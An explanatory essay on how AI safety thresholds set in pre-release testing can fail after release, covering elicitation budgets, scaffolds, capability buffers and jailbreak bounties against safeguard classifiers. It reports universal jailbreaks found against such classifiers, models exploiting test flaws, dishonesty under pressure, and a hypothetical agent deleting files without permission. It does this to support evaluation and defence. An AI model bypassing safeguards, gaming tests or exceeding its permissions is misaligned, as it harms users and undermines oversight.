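# Why AI safety thresholds measured before release may not hold after it

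## What a pre-release threshold measures, and what release assumes about it

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models, test each new one before public release. They measure what the model can do, how often it misbehaves and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or limiting who may use it. The company then compares the results with its safety thresholds, which are levels of capability, misbehaviour or safeguard strength that it sets in advance to decide whether, or in what form, to release a model. Public release means letting anyone use the model through a hosted service or publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it.

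Twelve companies published policies on such risks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI firms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say a sound policy uses if-then rules: if a measure of risk reaches a stated level, the company must raise its protections to a matching level, or pause if it cannot. The policies are starting to carry legal weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have one, and a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

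Developers take these measurements in a restricted setting, where only they, chosen evaluators or approved partners can use the model. The decision to release concerns a setting where anyone can use it. A score from the first setting holds in the second only if many assumptions are true.

### Who tests, and with what access

The developer tests its own model and brings in outsiders for further testing. OpenAI describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its methods, and testing by experts on real tasks from their own fields. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute examines leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more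 than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is also no agreement on how much outside tests can establish. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. The AI Security Institute has itself said the science is too new for such tests to certify a system as safe.

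What outside evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and may allow fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. White-box access is unrestricted. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, though more generous forms of it can include switching off the filters or using a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

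Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious problems but cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Evaluators may also know little about what the developer found. In one case, OpenAI told the evaluation group METR only that its own results did not contradict METR's.

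### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines it as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI research, which a model crosses by doubling the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace fit into one. Even with these figures, Anthropic had to clarify within weeks that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is also hard. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below an earlier threshold for AI research, it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult, and more subjective than it would like.

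A misbehaviour threshold limits how often a model may act badly. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. This threshold is exact, but the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected to the same criterion in an earlier xAI policy, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own.

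A safeguard threshold concerns how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. A developer might therefore require that a team of experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. xAI's 2025 safeguard threshold was simpler, requiring the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry. Such a rate doesn't measure effort, because a persistent expert may need only an afternoon to get past the safeguards of a model that refuses 19 in 20 plain questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accordingly ties any claim about safeguards against expert misuse to the strongest credible attack under a stated budget.

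Many thresholds have no number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since the end of June, requires evaluation before public release, but it replaces the previous version's two rates with terms such as "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" to describe the test for accepting a risk. Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness across the industry, with all twelve companies scoring below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a threshold isn't measurable, outsiders have little way to tell whether a model has crossed it.

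### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may contain the information and refuse to give it, or may not contain it at all. A test of the finished product can easily fail to distinguish the two cases.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should therefore test models both without and with safeguards. The test without safeguards, on a model that refuses nothing, estimates the harm someone could do if the protections failed through a jailbreak, fine-tuning or theft of the weights. The test with safeguards measures what a user can get out of the product as the company serves it.

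Tests of dangerous ability and tests of refusal together sort models into four cases. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses reliably is probably safe to release in any form, including as open weights. A model that lacks the abilities but complies with dangerous requests may be safe today, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards. If a model has the abilities and refuses reliably, offering it as a hosted service may be acceptable, but publishing its weights is not, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A model that has the abilities and refuses unreliably is not safe to release in any form until its safeguards improve.

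Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions were mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equal in a report on knowledge alone, since both scored 70–75%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%.

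The other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 55% and 45% on knowledge and complied about as rarely as o1. Whether any of the four is "safe" depends on where the thresholds are set. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, sets them at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and calls them arbitrary. If the accuracy threshold were 80%, all four models would pass on capability. Thirty-nine questions and a stand-in for knowledge are a thin basis for judging any particular model, but they are enough to show that a model can pass one test and fail the other.

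For some years, developers relied mainly on the test without safeguards to decide whether a model was safe to release. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the reasoning, which researchers call an inability argument, in early 2025: if a model cannot do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy models, predicted in the same article that such arguments would fail within a year.

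In some areas, developers can still argue that a model lacks the ability to do harm. Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and separately that the finished model refused to try. In other areas, that argument no longer holds. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had grown so much, and later released a single new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The case for releasing a model with dangerous abilities to the public depends on its safeguards, and so on the test with those safeguards in place.

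### A test result written out in full

One model can be part of several systems, so anyone reporting a score needs to name the whole system tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, than without those instructions. A score can also change depending on how testers count refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One included answers from the older model that takes over when Fable's safeguards block a request, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

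OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's full ability (known as elicitation) and the checks for anything that might have distorted the score. An invented result that meets most of these demands might read as follows:

Six professional red-teamers, who test systems by trying to make them fail with the owner's permission, tried to get Model M, version 3, to answer 200 restricted biology questions. Each spent 40 hours and $5,000 of computing, with the model's standard instructions and filters switched on. Two biologists graded every answer. The model gave a harmful answer to 6 of the questions (3%), which was below the 5% threshold the developer had set.

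The short version is "Model M passed". Nearly everything a reader would need in order to judge the result has dropped out of it.

### From the result to the release

The full result is a statement about six people, 200 questions and one system. "Model M is safe to release" is a statement about everyone who will ever use it. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which developers seldom write out. It has six premises:

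1. The measurement was right under test conditions. The model really did give harmful answers to 6 questions and not to 16.
2. The testers' skill, time and money match what users will bring. Nobody who tries harder than the six red-teamers, or knows more, will do much better.
3. The test inputs match later use in kind and number. The 200 questions are a fair sample of what people will ask, and asking millions of times brings out nothing that matters and that 200 questions missed.
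4. The model behaves the same whether or not it is tested.
5. The released system stays the one tested. Its weights, instructions, filters and tools remain as they were during the test.
6. The score still marks the same danger. If a rate below 5% meant an acceptable risk when the developer chose the threshold, it means that now.

Therefore, the released system stays on the safe side of the threshold in public use, and the threshold still separates acceptable risk from unacceptable.

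Which premise matters most depends on the threshold. The second matters most when someone is trying to get something out of the model, as with dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks. The third and fourth matter most for misbehaviour, which can occur without an attacker.

These assumptions also need not hold exactly. A developer can leave a gap, called a capability buffer, between the measured score and the threshold to allow for what the tests missed. But to choose the size of the buffer, the developer needs some idea of how far off the tests might be. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict the sixfold buffer the policy mentioned, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

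If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support. It may still be true, since a badly tested model can be harmless. It is more troubling when the test goes well and the conclusion is still false.

A hypothetical company sells a coding assistant and worries that it will delete customers' files without permission, so it sets a threshold of 5 deletions per 1,000 tasks. It runs 1,000 tasks of about ten minutes each and counts 2 deletions. The count is correct, and repeating the test gives much the same number. After release, customers give the assistant jobs that last all afternoon, and it deletes files in 30 per 1,000 of those, well over the threshold. The third premise was false, even though the rate on ten-minute tasks is still 2 per 1,000.

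Suppose instead that the assistant deleted files in 9 of the original 1,000 tasks, but the company's logging software missed 7 of them. The measurement is then wrong, and the first premise fails. Real evaluations contain such errors. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated that the model GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

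The two failures call for different remedies. The company with the faulty logs can find its mistake before release by rechecking the 1,000 tasks it already has. The company with the ten-minute tasks would find nothing wrong in its records, and an outside evaluator who repeated its test would only confirm the result of 2 in 1,000. To discover the problem, someone has to test the assistant on tasks that take an afternoon.

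## Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A model that solves a task in a test can do that task, but a failure shows only that the testers didn't get it to do the task with the instructions, tools and budget they gave it. If a model fails to break into a practice server, for example, the testers record a zero whether it lacked the skill, ran out of budget two steps from the end, or needed a debugging tool that nobody supplied.

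A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer with a capability threshold wants to know the upper bound. To treat the score as an upper bound, the developer has to assume that no user will get more out of the model than the testers did.

Good elicitation makes that assumption safer, but testers can miss even simple techniques. In the public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic ones, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability. Elsewhere the effect has been large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites work by METR on certain tasks in which a model acts by itself over many steps. On those tasks, changing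 the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did.

### What users can add without touching the weights

Even a person with an ordinary account can improve a model's performance considerably, most simply by letting it work for longer. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use on each task. With a higher cap, a model can check its work or start again after a mistake.

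For years, evaluators had little reason to raise the token cap, because models soon drifted off task and extra tokens didn't help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had changed by November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators typically allowed in cybersecurity tests.

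A user can also try the same thing many times. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An average of 5% over a set of tasks is harder to interpret. The model may have a small chance at every task, in which case repetition helps a lot, or it may always solve 1 task in 20 and never solve the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. Repetition can help a hacker, who usually knows when an attack has worked, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell a success from a failure, such as a patient with 20 different diagnoses.

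Prompts can also raise performance, for example by starting with a few solved problems similar to the one being asked. Users can connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. They can also put it inside a scaffold, which is software that runs the model as an agent. The scaffold passes the model the result of each action, keeps notes and may divide a job among several copies of the model.

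*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives two examples of what scaffolds can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Building such a system takes skill, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it for free. Some users also have resources that no developer can test with. For example, a government might combine a model with its own classified list of software flaws.

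Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level stays where it was. They are answering the objection that such improvements matter little because the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. Still, their answer seems right, and it is enough to cast doubt on a threshold, because a model that scores just below the threshold in testing doesn't need a large improvement to cross it.

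### The AISI study of test budgets

AISI measured how much one of these additions, the computing budget, changes a test result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

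Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. These limits were mostly far above what published evaluations allow. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the testers' software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The software marked each answer right or wrong in five of the ten attempts, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other five. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing cyber results from 71 short hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens each, and from a long simulated attack called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

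AISI's summary *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of tasks in the hacking exercises only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped earlier would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million also increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the study used only 12 of the problems.

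AISI also expressed the cyber results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress appear faster, with the trend in horizons about 60% steeper among models released over the past year.

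The 14-hour figure is rough. As METR pointed out in a note on ways to measure capability, AISI has said elsewhere that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. If a model fails hardly any of the tasks, there is little evidence of where its ability ends. But even a large error in the estimate would still leave a wide gap between 2 hours and 14.

AISI compared tokens with human working time on 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. This is a problem for safety testing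 because long, difficult tasks are often the ones a capability threshold is meant to catch.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

These results are easier to understand as a capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against its budget for each task. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only the success rate at the largest budget tested.

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so the 25-point rise in the illustration averages about 5.4 points per doubling.

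Suppose the developer has set a threshold of 20%. A model that solves 20% or more of the tasks needs stronger safeguards before release.

| Tokens per task | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Well below the threshold |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Just below the threshold |
| 50 million | 30% | Well above the threshold |

The curve crosses 20%, the success rate that would cause concern, at just under 14 million tokens. An evaluator who tests the model at 2 million tokens will correctly measure a quarter of that rate, while another who runs the same tasks at 50 million will correctly report that the model needs stronger safeguards.

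In AISI's tests, an attempt with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $33, which is unlikely to deter a criminal. Evaluators pay more because they need several attempts at many tasks, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks would still cost only about $3,600 at the same average price. The expense becomes serious when tasks are longer, or when the evaluator wants to follow the curve much further, since each additional 5.4 points takes twice as many tokens as the last.

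### Where more computing adds little

On some tests, scores do stop rising as the token budget grows. HealthBench tests how well models respond in conversations about health, and graders score the answers against criteria written by physicians. All six models in the main AISI experiment levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the cap to 10 million, more than 600 times as much, added 0.3 points, so a HealthBench score at the usual budget would have missed almost nothing that a longer run could add.

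In software engineering, the gain from a larger token budget depended on the starting budget. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on its two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models make changes to real software projects, nearly doubling the largest usual budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added just 0.3 points. Some evaluators already use large budgets for software tasks and so capture most of the gain, while others stop too early and miss it.

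METR's note says that, as a general rule, a single score is fine if spending beyond a reasonable amount hardly changes performance. An evaluator can check this by plotting performance against spending. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can test its own work, for instance by running code it has written, and less where feedback is weak or absent. If so, budget-limited tests will be most misleading for hacking and programming, and less so for giving advice. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding, because the evidence comes from only seven sets of tasks.

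A curve can also be flat because of how the test was run. On HealthBench, more time on a single attempt made almost no difference, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten short attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A budget that is large enough for one model may also be too small for a later one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off fairly early, while later ones generally kept improving.

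A user who has no answer key may get less out of a model than the testers did. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even if it went on to submit a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell furthest on HealthBench. Telling the model whether it was right also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The score is still a lower bound on what the model can do with that kind of help, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get. Evaluators need to ask whether the people they worry about could check the answers, as hackers often can.

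### Techniques that arrive after the model

Testers can raise a budget today if they have the money. They can't use a technique that nobody has invented yet.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such techniques improve a model. They reviewed published work on tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

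Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and some had a gain above 20. Some techniques required extra training, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, while others required none. For example, asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks without extra training, though the model had to run for about ten times as long. In one extreme case, a small version of the programming system AlphaCode generated a million candidate solutions per problem and beat a version that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but generated only a thousand.

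Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn against trusting any individual estimate. The original researchers may have picked benchmarks on which their techniques looked good. A gain can also look large because extra training does little for a particular benchmark, which makes almost any improvement seem equivalent to a huge training run. Many of the techniques help only in a narrow area, and the gains probably shrink when someone combines several techniques. Together, though, the estimates are good evidence that people can improve a finished model cheaply and by more than a small margin.

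Much of the 2023 list has since become routine. Reasoning at length is now built into many models, and as Goemans and colleagues note, standard tools and prompts are so common that they no longer change the safety assessment. A competent evaluator will already use them. The uncertainty now concerns more elaborate scaffolds and longer runs, where newer results are mixed. In the AISI experiments, which used the same software for every model, newer models generally reached higher scores on large budgets but gained less from splitting a budget into many short attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse when the testers split the budget ten ways. Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems of tools and agents to add more as the underlying models improve. If they are right, a developer can't assume that the next model will gain only as much from later techniques as the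 last one did.

### Leaving a buffer

Developers usually respond by leaving a capability buffer. Davidson and colleagues proposed one in 2023, calling it a safety buffer, so that a model would stay safe even after others improved it. They cite as an example Anthropic's first policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in just 10% of attempts and treated a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts may need only a better scaffold to succeed in most of them.

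Nobody seems to have a good way of deciding how big the buffer should be, though a developer can calculate how much to allow for a larger computing budget. Consider the model that gains 5.4 points per doubling, with a threshold of 20% and users who might use as many as 50 million tokens per task. If the developer tests at 10 million tokens, users can add 12.5 points, so it should act on any score above 7.5%. If it tests at 2 million, users can add 25 points, so even a model that failed every task could be over the threshold in use, and the only solution is to test with a larger budget.

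This calculation assumes that the developer knows the slope of the curve beyond the point where testing stopped. It may be possible to estimate that slope with little compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens a run. But the paper also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, so a developer could know that one model is better than another without knowing whether it will solve the particular task that matters.

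Future techniques are harder to allow for. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer in model scale, which the company later said it couldn't confidently establish. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single good technique could use up most of a sixfold margin in training compute, at least on the tasks it suits. Two or three together might exceed it. Without a better forecast of what people will invent, it is hard to justify choosing a factor of six over four or twenty.

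A more promising approach starts with the user. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift among developers from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. A developer might specify a small criminal group with $10,000 and three months, then give its own testers at least as much money and time. The buffer would then have to cover only what the group could do better than the testers, plus anything that might be invented in those three months. Its size would still be partly a guess, but outsiders could see what was being guessed and challenge it.

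### What the published policies promise

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies found commitments on elicitation in seven. Microsoft commits to scaling up its elicitation to match the resources of the people it is worried about. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available, but still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the whole point of these evaluations is to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair, though OpenAI describes its results accurately. Readers of the policy need to know how the company gets from the lower bound to a decision.

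Retesting partly addresses this problem, but companies' policies differ on what should trigger it. Amazon promises to re-evaluate its released models before major updates. Google DeepMind promises a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither trigger would apply if someone outside the company published a better scaffold for an unchanged model. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

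Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy covered improvements of this kind. It called for a new assessment once six months' worth of better elicitation and fine-tuning methods had accumulated. The company used a fixed period because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of those methods. It had earlier lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed elicitation. The change may well have produced better tests, but it also gave outsiders more time to find improvements before Anthropic tested again. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards and code repositories, and retesting when a new technique appears. For a hosted model, this seems more sensible than retesting on a fixed schedule.

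A numerical buffer also requires a score to compare with the threshold. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument for safety at each level of capability. This avoids false precision, but it means outsiders have no gap between score and threshold to inspect.

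Some companies can also act when they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Critical is the higher of the two capability levels in OpenAI's policy, and it calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI based the decision on expert judgment and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It did not have to show that Astra had crossed the threshold or estimate how much later improvements might increase its capabilities, but it did have to decide how much doubt was enough to act, and the policy sets no figure for that.

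## How safeguards fare when more people try to bypass them

A developer can release a model with dangerous abilities even if its safeguards can be broken. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with those models, some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find one. A public release gives access to many more people who may be willing to make that effort.

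### Why a success rate is not enough

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% of which worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. The rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful.

This is a large improvement, but about 440 of the 10,000 prompts still worked. An attacker can keep trying different prompts and may need only one that works. If the attacker posts it online, other people can use it without having to find their own.

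Evaluators try to measure how many hours or dollars it takes to find a working jailbreak. If one tester gets past the safeguards in seven hours, someone else may still know a quicker way.

Most such tests look for universal jailbreaks, which produce detailed and reliable answers to the great majority of questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, explains that anything less would be of little use to a novice, because making a weapon involves many steps and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

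### Anthropic's invited test and its public one

Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples that Claude generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

The company first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them two months to find a single jailbreak to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required about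 the same detail as an unguarded model would give. The best participant got answers to six questions that met this standard, counting all of that person's reports together.

One reported bypass seemed to succeed, but it relied on a fault in the software around the classifiers, so Anthropic did not count it as a classifier failure. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but either kind of failure would be equally useful to a criminal.

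From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, that another was borderline, and that the other two did not. It paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

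In one test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, while in the public test 339 people spent 3,700 hours and found one. The two counts use different criteria, so these figures alone don't show that the public tried harder. The 183 are participants who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The 339 equals the number of people who passed the first question in the public test, so it apparently leaves out anyone who tried that question and gave up.

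The figure of "over 3,000" hours is near the bottom of the range that Sharma and colleagues give for the bounty. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, which may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' own reports of the time they spent. If that estimate is roughly right, the invited group worked more hours in total than the public did, and averaged about 26 hours per active participant, compared with 11 for the public.

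| | Invited bounty | Public week |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 183 active participants | 339 who passed the first question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 |
| Time available | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading during the contest |
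| Largest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The most important difference may be the system being attacked. A developer can set a classifier to block doubtful requests as well as clearly harmful ones. The probably harmless requests it blocks as a result are its classifier margin, and a wide margin makes an attacker's job harder. The prototype in the bounty had a very wide margin, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. By the public week, Anthropic had a reworked version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude without classifiers, so the public was presumably attacking something much closer to a usable product.

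Anthropic points out two other ways the public week favoured attackers. The automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a live product, it could have investigated users who kept setting off the classifiers and fixed any weakness it found. Both points are fair, although people who attack a live product have much longer than seven days.

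The two tests differ in too many ways to show that the system failed because it was opened to everyone, but they do illustrate the limits of testing with a fixed set of attacks. When Sharma and colleagues ran their automated tests on the reworked system, no single method in the set produced answers to all ten questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Members of the public then found a universal jailbreak for a system of the same kind within a week.

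### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept running bounties as it rebuilt the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found in each, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the oldest version. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one.

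The newest version, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much better. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. The system also flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, so it didn't rely on refusing large numbers of harmless requests, as the 2025 prototype may have done.

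The newest version's advantage over the two just before it is less certain. Participants found only two high-risk vulnerabilities in one of those versions and five in the other. If they had found a second in the newest version, it would have had the highest rate per attempt of the three. Its testers also spent less than half as many hours as the public had spent in one week of 2025, and a limited search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no vulnerabilities exist.

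Two groups attacked one of the intermediate versions, which allows a comparison that the 2025 tests could not provide. No jailbreak in the bounty produced answers to all the questions in similar detail to an unguarded model's. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. A developer that had relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated how well the system was defended.

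### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked many companies' models, usually with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks were similarly effective, with success rates of 98% and 89%. AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

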